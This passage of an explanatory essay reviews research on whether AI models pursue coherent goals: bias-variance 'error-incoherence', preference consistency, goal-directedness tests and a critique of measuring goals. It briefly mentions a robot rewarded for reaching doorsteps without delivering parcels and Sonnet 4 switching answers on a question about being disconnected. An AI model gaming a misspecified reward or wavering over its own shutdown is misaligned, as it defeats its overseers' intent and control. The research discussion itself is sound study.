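Suppose a new version of a model reduces squared bias from 0.09 to 0.01 and variance from 0.01 to 0.005. Total error falls from 0.10 to 0.015, but variance's share of it rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The measure therefore more than triples, although both kinds of error have fallen. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would score 0.

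Critics made this objection soon after the researchers published their results, and argued that calling the ratio "incoherence" suggests confused reasoning or conflicting goals. The researchers replied that they wanted to know what a model's remaining errors look like, however many there are. They also accepted that the name had caused confusion. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

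The new name helps because the ratio measures something different from the coherence of a person's plans. If the dieter breaks her resolution in the same way every night, all of her error is bias and she scores 0. The mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five scores 80 per cent, although it has only one goal. A model that picked a goal at random at the start of each run and pursued it efficiently would also score high, even if every run was perfectly consistent. One of the researchers agreed that consistency within a run is a separate property, which they had not studied.

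Varying one's behaviour can also be the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time, can't be exploited, while a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, among systems whose state changes over time according to some rule, those that optimise a fixed objective are extremely rare, so we shouldn't expect training to produce one without considerable effort. Critics answered that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces those. The reply was that every useful property takes work, and that it remains open whether training will make models pursue the right goal before it makes them good at pursuing goals. That question seems reasonable, but the rarity of optimisers doesn't help to answer it.

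The researchers predict from their results that failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction depends on the training objective, which they believe matched the intended one fairly well in these tasks. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate the errors as models improve. For example, the robot that learned to reach doorsteps without parcels would do so more reliably.

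### Stated preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, seems to contradict the hot mess theory. The researchers gave language models choices across a wide range of scenarios and checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. They report that more capable models have more consistent preferences.

The two findings are compatible because the same improvement can raise both measures. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and gives the answer that fits this ranking 80 per cent of the time, while an improved version does so 95 per cent of the time. Those answers count as correct in the table, which shows the error for a single pair and the share of rounds of three choices that form a cycle.

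| | 80 per cent correct | 95 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Squared bias** | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| **Variance** | 0.16 | 0.0475 |
| **Error-incoherence** | 80% | 95% |
| **Rounds with a cycle** | 16% | about 5% |

The improved model contradicts itself less often, and a larger share of its remaining error is variance. The last row is the relevant one for judging whether the model has a stable ranking.

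A stable ranking of outcomes in a model's answers may have little to do with what the model pursues. People who write about rescuing strangers mostly agree that it is better to save ten than two, and a model that imitates them will give consistent answers about rescues, even if no such ranking guides its actions when it books flights or repairs software. To test whether the ranking guides its actions, researchers would have to give the model a task in which acting on its stated preference would hinder another of its aims, and see whether it still did so.

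Averages can also hide instability on particular questions. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical.

### Using an ability when a task calls for it

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks ability rather than commitment to the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, tries to separate these two causes. The researchers first test a model's relevant abilities in isolation, then calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with its actual performance. They evaluated models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

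For example, suppose a model reliably finds the cheapest of 20 suppliers when that is its only task. When it has to organise a whole conference, it checks only five and picks the cheapest of those, although it is able to save more money. In this respect the result resembles the one from software repair, where models often failed a unit test that they passed in another run.

Everitt and his co-authors describe the shortfall as unwillingness to use an ability, but it could also be an inability to combine several abilities. Organising a conference means keeping track of the budget, the dates and the guest list while comparing suppliers, and a model may be unable to do all of this at once even if it can do each part separately. Reminders during the task could help test this. If a model compares every supplier once it is reminded to, inability becomes a less likely explanation.

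Arghal and colleagues dealt with ability differently, by changing the mazes in which they tested GPT-OSS-20B. The model did worse in harder mazes, but about as well when the changes left the difficulty the same. It also coped with mazes where it had to reach an intermediate goal first. A model that had only memorised common layouts would probably have done worse after such changes, so this is some evidence that GPT-OSS-20B was heading for the goal, even though it sometimes went off course towards useless keys.

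None of these tests covers a model released in 2026. *Utility Engineering* and Everitt's evaluation date from the first four months of 2025, and the models in *The Hot Mess of AI* are only slightly newer. The results may become outdated, but anyone can repeat the tests on a current system.

### Whether a goal can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard would not expect newer models to settle the matter, because they think goal-directedness only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They argue that it is hard to determine a system's exact goal, and that other agents add a further problem. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and each can see which way the other turns. If one turns away from the smell, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To calculate the second mouse's best move, researchers need to know what it believes about the first,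 including what it thinks the first believes about it. This calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out, and the standard methods avoid it by assuming that the other mouse doesn't respond.

They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse could find cheese every time by searching for something yellow, and someone who looked inside the mouse for a representation of cheese would find none. They cite research on real mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task, and conclude that an animal needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it.

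Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations, for example how persistent they are, instead of trying to measure their goals. Such observations would be valuable, particularly for systems that work alongside people and other systems. But they don't avoid the problem, because an observer can't call a system persistent without saying what it persists in doing. If the mouse ignores a white cheese and runs to a yellow sponge, it has persisted in looking for something yellow and given up on the cheese.

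The objection therefore limits what a score can mean, but it does not make the score arbitrary. Once researchers specify which object they are counting, another team that repeats the test should get the same count, whatever either team thinks the mouse wants.
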